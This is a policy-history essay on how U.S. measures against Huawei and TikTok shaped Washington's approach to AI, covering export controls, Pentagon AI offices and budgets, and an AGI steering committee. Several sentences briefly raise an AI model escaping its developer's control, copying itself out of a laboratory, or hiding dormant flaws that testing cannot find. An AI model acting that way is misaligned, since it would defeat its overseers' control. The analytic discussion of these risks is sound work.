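In February 2011, Huawei published an open letter denying that its equipment was a security risk and inviting a full investigation. The House Intelligence Committee accepted that November and began the first big inquiry. Its staff toured Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, and in September 2012 the committee questioned officials of Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival, at an open hearing. According to the committee's *Chairman Rogers and Ranking Member Ruppersberger Warn American Companies*, Chinese executives had never testified before Congress until then.

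In October 2012, the House Intelligence Committee's Republican chair and senior Democrat published *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* (Rogers and Ruppersberger, 2012), which concluded that neither Huawei nor ZTE could be trusted to be free of foreign state influence. They made nonbinding recommendations that government systems exclude the companies' equipment, that the panel that screens foreign investment block their acquisitions, and that private network operators buy from other vendors.

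Congress turned part of the advice into law six years later, in the NDAA for 2019. Section 889 of that act lists equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three Chinese makers of surveillance cameras and radios. Part A, which took effect in August 2019, bars federal agencies from buying any system in which the listed equipment is "a substantial or essential component", a phrase quoted in *Section 889 Policies*. Part B also bars them from contracting with companies that use such equipment, even in business unrelated to the government. The defense secretary may add other companies after consulting the intelligence director or the FBI, as JD Supra's *The List of Forbidden Products Grows* explains, but only if they have ties to the government of China, the only country the section covers.

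The same NDAA contained the Export Control Reform Act, which gave the Commerce Department a permanent legal basis for controlling exports. In May 2019 Commerce used it to add Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List. Exporting American goods or technology to any organization on the list requires a license, and officials were to deny licenses for Huawei by default. By August 2020 the list included 153 Huawei companies.

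Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on the Entity List. They can add a company by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). This is good evidence for the institutional explanation, because the rule can keep a restriction in place even after most of the officials have changed their minds.

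### How the rule reaches foreign factories

The Entity List alone did not stop Huawei from buying chips made outside the United States. In 2020 the Commerce Department blocked most of those purchases by extending the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a chip for Huawei. The chip has never been in the United States and contains no American parts, but the factory makes it with equipment built from American technology. The rule treats the factory, or an essential machine in it, as a "direct product" of that technology, so American law covers the chip it produces. The factory therefore needs a license from Washington to sell the chip to Huawei.

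The first version, in May 2020, applied to chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so in August Commerce extended the rule to covered chips of any design. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), a seller needs a license if it knows that a covered item will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders, or if Huawei takes any part in the sale. Officials would consider applications case by case if the items could support only 4G or older networks, and with a presumption of refusal for anything more advanced.

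The change was larger than it looked, because the 2020 version of the rule depends on who the buyer is and hardly at all on what the product does. *Out of Control*, a law review comment critical of the rule, dates it to 1959 and reports that for sixty years it covered mainly military goods and satellites. Seagate, a disk-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, broke the new version by selling ordinary hard drives to Huawei. The drives needed no license of their own, and the machines that coated them in Singapore were there legally, but the sale was a violation because those machines were products of controlled American technology.

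### Pressure on allies

The State Department tried to get other governments to do the same. In August 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo expanded the Clean Network, a program that asked countries and companies to keep Chinese suppliers out of their mobile networks, app stores, cloud services and undersea cables. The program had no legal force abroad. American officials had also warned allies that using Huawei could put intelligence sharing at risk.

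Britain was the most important case, because it had studied Huawei's equipment for years and thought it could manage the risk. In January 2020 its government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of the country's 5G networks. In July it reversed the decision, banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers said the American export rule of May 2020 had changed the technical assessment, because Huawei would have to replace American technology in its products with alternatives that British experts could not vouch for. The government also had domestic reasons to act, since backbench Conservatives had been threatening to rebel. But the export rule had made Huawei's equipment riskier to depend on, so Washington had not needed to convince British engineers that the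 company was spying.

Other governments were harder to persuade. Ryan and Burman found that many allies and other countries still chose Huawei's cheaper equipment, and that the company remained a leading supplier of 5G base stations. Washington was well practiced in the procedure it later applied to AI, but its results abroad had been mixed.

### Rip and replace

Removing Huawei's equipment from American networks turned out to be slow and expensive. The big carriers used little of it, but rural carriers had bought it because it was cheap. Their trade association told the Commerce Department in 2020 that as many as a quarter of rural carriers had some. For a little over a year after the Entity List decision, Commerce issued temporary licenses so that existing networks could keep running.

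Congress created a program, usually called "rip and replace", through which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) pays carriers to remove Chinese equipment and buy substitutes. Congress first authorized $1 billion and then appropriated $1.9 billion, but the approved costs came to $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The FCC could at first cover only about 39.5 percent of each carrier's approved costs. Congress did not close the $3.08 billion gap until December 2024, when it used another NDAA to let the FCC borrow the money. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with money from an auction of radio frequencies, according to Krishnan's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026).

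By June 2026, six years after the program became law, carriers had certified that the work was finished for 53 of 126 applications from smaller providers. *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a House inquiry that August still found gaps in the wider effort. The institutional explanation fits this record if it is a claim about which remedies Washington tries first, not about how smoothly it carries them out.

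### Why inference was enough

Most of the public evidence against Huawei concerned matters such as sanctions and intellectual property rather than spying through its networks. When Commerce put the company on the Entity List, it cited as an example a 13-count indictment centered on violations of American sanctions on Iran. Rogers and Ruppersberger described a pattern of disregard for other companies' intellectual property, and reported that unnamed American companies had seen "odd or alerting incidents" with Chinese equipment. They did not attempt a full review of the equipment's flaws, which they said was beyond the committee's expertise, and they kept further information in a classified annex. Techdirt's *Congress Still Trying To Fund Plan To Rip Huawei Gear Out* (2024) complained that officials had alleged mass spying without much public evidence.

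Officials inferred the rest from China's laws and from Huawei's position in China. The 2012 investigators thought Chinese law would oblige Huawei to cooperate if the government asked to use the company's systems. They also noted that Huawei had a Communist Party committee and would not explain what the committee did. In a 2019 speech quoted in Reason's *A Silicon Curtain Descends*, Vice President Mike Pence made the legal point more bluntly, saying that companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military".

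The investigators granted that the companies' failure to cooperate did not prove wrongdoing. They argued that China had the means, opportunity and motive to tamper with the equipment, and that nobody could rule out tampering. Huawei had offered to let outside experts test its products, but Rogers and Ruppersberger replied that no known technique finds every flaw in a complex finished system, especially one that a clever insider has hidden. A test also covers only one version in one configuration, and the supplier keeps sending updates. If an implant could disable power grids or banks during a war, even a small chance of one might justify buying from another supplier.

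This is a reasonable rule for choosing suppliers, since a buyer need not prove sabotage before going elsewhere. The Commerce Department also needed only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company posed a significant risk. Excluding Huawei cost the United States fairly little, because European companies sold similar equipment and no American giant depended on Huawei's network business. The argument's weakness is that good behavior could never refute it, because a company with a spotless record would still have had the means and opportunity to do harm and would still have been subject to Chinese law.

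### What carried over to AI

The legal tools carried over most directly. The foreign direct product rule extended the October 2022 chip controls to factories in Asia, and Commerce later applied it to the memory that AI chips need. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that the rule covers Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean companies that make much of that memory, because they use American chipmaking equipment. *Out of Control* counts nearly 100 organizations with alleged ties to China's AI industry that are now under the version of the rule first written for Huawei. Some controls also still target Huawei, which now makes AI chips. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* describes guidance that names three of those chips as probably subject to American controls wherever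 they are used.

The No Adversarial AI Act of 2025 would follow the pattern of section 889 by keeping products out of federal agencies because of where their maker is based.

Some of the same people were involved too, although it is hard to say how many. Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced a bill in 2018 to keep Huawei out of government systems, cosponsored the 2025 resolution on American AI dominance. Matt Pottinger, who worked on Huawei at the Trump White House, was a witness at the select committee's first hearing in 2023. The overlap in offices is much better documented. The Commerce bureau that wrote the Huawei rules, for example, also wrote the chip rules.

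The argument from worst-case dependence changed least. The 2012 investigators feared an implant that would stay hidden until a crisis. In 2025, Representative Neal Dunn asked about dormant Chinese AI, which is the same concern applied to a language model.

### When the supplier is American

Huawei was a foreign supplier, and the government could keep its products out. American companies build the most capable AI, so excluding foreign products would do little about most of what people fear from AGI. A purchasing ban on Chinese models would not stop an American model from escaping its developer's control. Export controls apply to American companies only when they send something abroad, so a company can train a dangerous system in Texas without an export license.

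One argument from the Huawei campaign also applies to American AI. If testing a finished product cannot rule out hidden flaws in a telephone switch, it is unlikely to rule them out in a large language model, whose own developers cannot fully explain how it works. If Congress had followed the 2012 reasoning consistently, it would have asked for oversight of design and training at American laboratories. Members mostly applied it to Chinese models. Habit can explain this, since the offices that knew the argument dealt with China. But Washington also has long experience of regulating dangerous products made at home, such as aircraft and medicines, and the agencies that do so offered another way to handle AGI. The availability of the Huawei tools is only part of the explanation, because it does not fully account for why AGI went to the China offices instead.

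Existing institutions can explain why export controls were the instrument under discussion, but not how tightly a given president would set them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and infers that the US has not raced consistently.

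In March 2026 the Pentagon used a tool of this kind against an American AI company, designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received the label before, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) compared the penalty to Huawei's. According to Quartz (2026), the Pentagon relied on two statutes Congress had written to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries. An institutionalist would expect an agency in a new kind of dispute to use a power it already has.

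The power worked less well against an American company. Huawei had challenged section 889 in a federal court in Texas and lost in 2020. Anthropic also sued, and in August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. Lin observed that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after designating it, which was hard to reconcile with a "genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". The dispute was over the terms on which the military could use the models. Neither statute provides for testing whether a model is safe or for stopping a company from training one.

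## The institutional explanation: the 2024 TikTok law and its limits

Agencies took most of the actions against Huawei, often using powers that Congress had put into defense bills. TikTok is a harder test of the institutional explanation, because Congress passed a law specifically to address it and a president then declined to enforce that law. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of April 2024 barred American app stores from offering TikTok, and American companies from hosting it, unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold the app's American business. If institutions settle such questions regardless of who is in charge, a change of president should not have affected whether the law was enforced.

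### Why the first attempts failed

By 2024 TikTok had more than 170 million users in the United States. ByteDance developed and maintained the app's recommendation algorithm in China. American officials feared that Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand over those users' data, and that Beijing could secretly use the algorithm to change what users saw.

In August 2020 President Trump tried to address these dangers by executive order. His first order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets presidents restrict foreign transactions during an emergency, and the Commerce Department listed the prohibited dealings with ByteDance. Federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect because they exceeded the president's powers under the act, as the Supreme Court recounted in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Days after the first order, Trump issued a second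 that told ByteDance to sell. The company challenged it, and in 2021 the court paused the case so that the Biden administration could seek a solution short of a sale.

ByteDance's proposal, Project Texas, would have stored American users' data in the United States on another company's infrastructure. The algorithm and source code would have stayed in China under ByteDance's control, with some safeguards. Officials negotiated through 2021 and 2022, decided that the plan left too much risk, and never signed an agreement. Export controls had hurt Huawei badly but were little use against an app coming into the country, so the coalition needed a new statute.

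### From bill to law in fifty days

Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who led the House select committee on China, introduced the bill on March 5, 2024. LegiPlex (2024) lists cosponsors ranging from Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, to Seth Moulton, the Massachusetts Democrat who later wanted a Geneva Convention for AI. The select committee could not act on the bill, so it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which approved it on March 7. The House passed it on March 13 under suspension of the rules, according to the Congressional Record (2024). This procedure limits debate and bars floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority.

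The Senate received the bill the next day and sent it to its commerce committee (LegiScan, *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, 2024), where it stalled. In April, House leaders put a revised version into a national security bill and combined that bill with aid for Ukraine, Israel and the Indo-Pacific. The Senate passed the whole package in a single vote, and President Biden signed it on April 24.

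| Date (2024) | Vote | Result | Republicans | Democrats and allied independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 7 | Energy and Commerce Committee, on the TikTok bill | 50–0 | All in favor | All in favor |
| March 13 | House, on the TikTok bill | 352–65 | 197–15 | 155–50 |
| April 20 | House, on the security bill containing the revised text | 360–58 | 186–25 | 174–33 |
| April 23 | Senate, on the whole aid package | 79–18 | 31–15 | 48–3 |

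The March 13 House vote is the best measure of what members thought about TikTok. About 93 percent of the Republicans who voted supported the bill, against 76 percent of the Democrats. The Senate vote is much weaker evidence, since a senator who wanted to arm Ukraine had to accept the TikTok provisions too. The Supreme Court later cited the two votes together as "striking bipartisan support", which makes senators' enthusiasm for the TikTok law look better established than it was.

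The preparation had taken far longer than fifty days. *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's report on the bill, lists five classified briefings for members or staff between March and November 2023, one of them open to the entire House. Senior officials briefed the select committee in January 2024 and the commerce committee in February. The commerce committee also voted 43 to 0 to meet behind closed doors on the day it voted on the bill, and did so. Most members had therefore been able to hear the government's case before they saw the bill.

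The bill also provided for a sale, so members could say they were not banning an app their constituents liked. The April version gave ByteDance 270 days to find a buyer, up from 180, and let the president extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a sale was making progress. The longer deadline addressed the concerns of senators who thought the original was too short, and because the bill was part of the aid package, it did not have to compete separately for floor time in the Senate.

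### A general problem with a Chinese remedy

In March 2023, the commerce committee questioned TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, at a hearing whose title referred to protecting Americans' privacy and protecting children online. American social media companies raise both problems, but the law that followed a year later covers only apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The aid package also included the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which limits the personal data that brokers can sell to those four countries but leaves them free to sell the same information to most other buyers.

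Absorption predicts this pattern. Congress had argued for years about a general privacy law without passing one, but it quickly agreed on the part of the problem that involved a foreign adversary. The unanimous committee vote is especially telling because Energy and Commerce handles health care, energy, consumer protection and much else, and was not a China committee. The existence of offices with a stake in China policy can explain who wrote the bill, but not, by itself, why all fifty members voted for it. By 2024 the coalition's premise had spread well beyond the bodies that existed to promote it.

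### The case against the law

Opponents argued that the government was closing a place where Americans speak to each other. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, voted against the bill in March and argued that shutting down media platforms is what America's adversaries do. He had access to more of the secret evidence than almost anyone else in the House, so the briefings evidently did not persuade everyone who knew the subject well. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, called the bill a "Trojan horse" because it also lets the president designate other foreign-controlled apps.

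The other complaint was that the public could not check the government's claims, although there was more public evidence than there had been against Huawei. The House committee's report cited press accounts that, according to leaked recordings, ByteDance staff in China had repeatedly accessed private data on American users, and that employees had used the app's data to track particular Americans. A former employee alleged in court that the Communist Party had used TikTok data to follow protesters in Hong Kong in 2018. The first two cases showed that the company could misuse its access to Americans' data, but not that the Chinese government had obtained the data. What officials told members in the briefings remained secret.

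ByteDance, TikTok and a group of its users took both arguments to court. A federal appeals court upheld the law in December 2024. The Supreme Court upheld it without dissent on January 17, 2025, a week after hearing the case.

The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech enough for the First Amendment to apply, though Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought it plainly did. They found that the aim of keeping Americans' data from China had nothing to do with what anyone said on TikTok, so the law faced only intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the government needs an important purpose and may not restrict substantially more speech than the purpose requires. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The Court replied that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, and that the government could reasonably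 infer that China might demand the data even if China had never used its power over ByteDance.

The fear of propaganda was harder to defend because it concerned what people might see. The Court avoided the question by finding that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was more skeptical of the propaganda rationale: "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The decision to rely only on the public record, and not on the classified evidence, partly answers the complaint about secrecy. But the Court's reasoning resembles the 2012 case against Huawei, which also lacked proof of misuse.

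### A year without enforcement

The law was due to take effect on January 19, 2025, the last full day of Biden's term. Biden said he would not enforce the deadline (Fitzhenry, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*, 2025). Trump had changed his mind since 2020 and now promised to save the app. He had asked the Supreme Court to delay the ban, a request that the ruling did not mention, according to the Free Speech Center. TikTok briefly went offline that weekend and told its users that Trump had said he would work on a solution.

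On his first day in office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He renewed the pause in April, in June and twice in September. The act allowed one extension of at most 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was under way. It set a penalty of up to $5,000 per user for companies that kept distributing the app, or up to $850 billion for 170 million users. App stores and hosting companies were relying on the president's assurance that the government would not collect the penalty.

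In September 2025 Trump declared that a joint venture plan met the law's requirements, and ByteDance completed the deal on January 22, 2026, as Berg reported in *TikTok Seals Joint Venture Deal For US Operations* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the new company, just under the 20 percent at which the act treats a company as foreign-controlled. Oracle, the private-equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each took 15 percent, according to iClarified's *TikTok Finalizes U.S. Joint Venture to Secure App's Operations* (2026), and other investors hold the rest.

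Whether the deal satisfies the act depends mostly on the algorithm. A qualifying sale must end any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The joint venture stores American data on Oracle's servers, reviews the app's code and retrains the algorithm on American data. Fortune (2026) observed that this arrangement looks a lot like a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier, and that it will continue to earn ByteDance meaningful revenue. In March 2026 investors in rival companies sued the president in the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, their lawyer, Ballou (2026), argued that the extensions were illegal and that the joint venture and ByteDance still have a "deep" working relationship, and asked to add a former TikTok employee as a petitioner. The government said it would ask the court to dismiss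 the case.

The executive branch went further in July 2026, when the Justice Department concluded that federal employees may use TikTok on government devices, despite the 2022 ban on apps from any entity "owned by" ByteDance. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) interprets "owned" to mean a controlling stake and takes many of its facts from a letter by the joint venture's own lawyer. On August 10, the White House budget director withdrew the government-wide ban, notifying agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought 2026).

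### How the coalition responded

In January 2025, Republican Senators Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska said there was no legal basis for an extension once the law had taken effect and that TikTok could return only after cutting its ties to China. Congress did nothing to enforce that position. After the September order, the House Republican Policy Committee's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* presented Trump's plan as the way to implement the act. Other lawmakers said the deal left China able to manipulate what Americans see, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), which summarized a report by The Information.

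John Moolenaar, the select committee's chair, promised a public hearing with the joint venture's leaders in 2026. TikTok's American security chief agreed to testify on September 15 (Rozen, 2026, *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*), but the company pulled out. Its representatives are now due at a public roundtable on December 15, nearly eleven months after the deal closed. The quiet acceptance of the deal suggests that many members of Congress ranked the danger below other concerns. But members may believe in a danger and still avoid a fight with their own party's president, so Masnick, Bode and colleagues (2026) go too far in *tiktok ban*, a series of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, when they take that acceptance as evidence that the security case was never serious.

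The law was easy to set aside because only the attorney general could seek penalties and only the president could decide whether a sale qualified. Removing a company from the Entity List, by contrast, takes a unanimous vote of several departments. To overrule Trump, Congress would have had to pass a new law, probably over his veto. Enforcement would also have angered millions of TikTok users, whereas few American voters cared which companies made their telephone switches.

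The act still had some effect. ByteDance owned all of TikTok's American business before the law and now owns less than a fifth of the joint venture. It is very unlikely to have given up the rest without the threat of a ban. Congress forced a change of ownership, while the president decided when it happened and how complete it was. This fits Krasner's argument that presidents can overrule the machinery of government when they care about an issue, and Trump has used similar freedom over chip sales to China. For AGI, the TikTok case suggests that a bill against a Chinese AI company could have won a majority under almost any congressional leadership, but its effect would have depended a good deal on who was president.

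The coalition has kept its view of ByteDance after losing control over the remedy, much as the advocacy coalition framework would predict for a core belief. In November 2026 the Select Committee on the CCP (2026) published a new demand from Moolenaar that Microsoft not sell AI to ByteDance.

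## The institutional explanation: defense and intelligence offices and their budgets

The measures against Huawei and TikTok dealt with foreign suppliers, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use AI themselves. Competition with China has been one of their main priorities since the 2018 National Defense Strategy. They had staff, money and a standing reason to watch China before many members of Congress had asked about AGI. If institutions explain why Washington saw AGI as a contest, the explanation should be strongest for these agencies.

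### Why a defense office would see a race

Defense programs compete for money, and officials defend them by citing the department's official goals. The 2027 budget *Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, as the Trump administration has called the Defense Department since September 2025, lists four such goals, including deterring China. Officials seeking money for a new technology can easily argue that China might get it first. It is much harder to base a budget request on the argument that the technology is dangerous whoever builds it, because the Pentagon has no program for slowing American companies down.

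Intelligence agencies also have a legal reason to focus on foreign laboratories. Their job is to collect information about foreigners, and the law restricts what they may gather on Americans. An analyst who has to write about AGI will therefore write about laboratories in Beijing and Hangzhou, even if the most capable systems are in California and an accident is perhaps most likely there. This can happen even if the analyst is neither hawkish nor ambitious. It is consistent with Schub's finding that an adviser's office predicts the adviser's knowledge better than it predicts their preferences.

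Both reasons concern how an office will describe AGI once somebody raises it. Neither gives the office much reason to raise it first.

### The offices and their jobs

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a team to get machine learning into military use quickly. Its software identified objects in drone video so that analysts did not have to watch all of it. Work justified the project partly by the need to keep up with capable competitors, but its first assignment was the campaign against the Islamic State, which had no AI industry. Google left the project after its employees protested in 2018. The current Maven Smart System combines intelligence for commanders and helps them choose targets.

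The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center followed in 2018, to spread AI across the armed services. That year Congress also required the Pentagon to put a senior official in charge of AI, in the same defense act that banned Huawei's equipment from federal systems. In 2022 the center merged with the department's data office and its team of software specialists to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability*. Its job was to strengthen and integrate data, AI and digital tools across the department. The office's chief reported directly to the deputy secretary, a change that the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* links to a wish to give AI higher priority.

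The office lost that direct line in August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it under the research and engineering branch. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* objected to the move, arguing that adoption would decide whether the American or the Chinese military won the AI race. People who want a military AI office to have more standing can nearly always make this argument, whatever they think about AGI.

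In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office, after the government's new official name for AI in general. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported that the office's mission and existing programs would stay the same. Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

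The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, opened its AI Security Center in 2023. Congress wrote the center into law a year later. In the defense act for 2026, Congress directed it to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, as the legal site Lawfare explains. The same precautions could also make it harder for a model to copy itself out of a laboratory, but Congress defined the task as protection against rival states.

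The Energy Department's laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. They can test whether an AI model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, which few civilian bodies could do because the relevant knowledge is secret. In a memorandum signed in June 2026, President Trump told the department to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, its program for using AI in science.

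In October 2021, CIA Director William Burns created one center for China and another for new technology and other cross-border problems. The director of national intelligence, who coordinates the CIA and the other intelligence agencies, must give priority to studying other countries' AI technology, uses and policies where these threaten the United States. Congress has also provided for chief AI officers to deal with the intelligence agencies' own use of AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025).

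Most of these jobs involve using AI, protecting it, or finding out what foreigners are doing with it. None of the offices decides whether an American company may train a more dangerous system.

### What the budget figures count

The Pentagon's spending requests for AI have grown enormously, but the headline figures measure different things.

| Fiscal year of request | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
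| 2021 | About $0.8 billion | AI |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems, mostly drones |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI and a network linking the services' sensors, weapons and commanders |
| 2027 | $54.0 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems |

The first two figures come from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Even the 2024 request for AI was only about 0.2 percent of the Pentagon's total request that year.

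The 2026 figure of $13.4 billion is for autonomy, and most of it pays for vehicles. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports that $9.4 billion was for unmanned aircraft and $1.7 billion for unmanned ships. A remotely piloted drone counts toward the total even if it uses little AI. The request also spread the money over 348 budget lines (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*), so an outsider would struggle to separate spending on AI from spending on airframes. The difference between the $1.8 billion and the $13.4 billion is therefore not a sevenfold rise in AI spending, because the smaller figure was for software.

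The 2027 request lists AI and autonomy separately, with $58.5 billion for AI and the command network. Of that, $46.0 billion is for computing infrastructure. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes government-owned systems, some contractor-run capacity, regional computing centers near military commands and portable units for the field. Another $6.8 billion would go to adding existing AI to weapons, offices and other systems, $2.3 billion to Maven and a related targeting network, and $2.2 billion to AI research and development.

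The Department of War assumed that Congress would provide the $46.0 billion through a budget bill separate from the yearly appropriations. Without that money, the request for AI and the command network falls to $12.5 billion. That is still far above the 2024 figure for AI, although the two totals don't count the same programs.

The drone figures overlap too. The $53.6 billion drone initiative includes $14.4 billion for defending against other countries' drones, and the remaining $39.2 billion is also counted in the $54.0 billion for autonomy. The budget overview gives a total of $20.6 billion for countering unmanned systems, while the Department of War's slides, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), give the same figure for autonomous systems outside the drone initiative. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that funding for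 one little-known group that tests drones with special forces would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a year. Little of this is spending on AGI, even on a generous definition.

The civilian body closest to AI safety is much smaller. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. For fiscal 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute, while the Pentagon requested 180 times as much for AI. That ratio exaggerates the difference in priority, because testing a model costs far less than equipping an army with one. But the Pentagon still had far more money to hire people and buy computers when AGI became a political subject.

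Oversight within the Pentagon was also thinly staffed. The office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), an account of a Government Accountability Office audit.

### Two presidential memoranda

President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, signed in October 2024, addressed both competition with other countries and the dangers of AI. Biden warned that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors if the government was slow to use AI, and he made protecting the American AI industry from spying a high priority for counterintelligence. He also made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for companies willing to have their most advanced models tested.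 The NSA was to test whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department was to test them for nuclear and radiological dangers. The policy therefore gave a small civilian office a central role in national security and relied on the security agencies for knowledge it lacked.

Trump rescinded and replaced that memorandum on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to adopt AI faster and buy from several suppliers to gain a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. It is not addressed to the commerce secretary and gives no task to NIST's center, which may still test models under other orders. The NSA's center kept a prominent role and is to help companies protect their models, including from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs.

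Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from careful governance to fast adoption. That is right about the emphasis, but Trump kept some of the concern with control. Agencies must use AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and must prioritize research on those qualities. They must also ensure that no company can switch off or secretly alter a system the military depends on, so "control" in the memorandum also covers the government's power over its suppliers.

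The published text mentions neither China nor AGI. Its language about adversaries could apply to a race with China or with any other rival. The two presidents who issued the memoranda oversaw the same departments, but their memoranda gave the civilian safety office very different roles. This difference counts against the strongest version of the institutional explanation.

### Contracts with the AI companies

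In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for a combined maximum of $800 million. The companies were to build prototypes for military and office work, including AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps.

The department later offered commercial models to its whole workforce through a website called GenAI.mil. Google's Gemini was available first, and xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined it in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By then the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic.

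The contracts gave the Pentagon a stake in the companies' success and gave the companies a reason to describe their work in the Pentagon's terms. They are weaker evidence that defense offices shaped Washington's view of AGI. An officer can buy a chatbot to summarize reports without believing that later models will match people at nearly everything. Three of the contracts also came weeks after the House select committee's hearing on AGI, too late to have shaped what members said there.

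### A committee on AGI

The clearest assignment on AGI came from Congress. On July 31, 2025, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill requiring the Pentagon to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee (U.S. Senate, 2025). House and Senate negotiators put a version into the NDAA for 2026 under a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described the provision shortly before the NDAA passed. The NDAA became law on December 18, 2025.

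AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the final text. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, whose members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026, to establish it. The committee must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on December 31, 2027.

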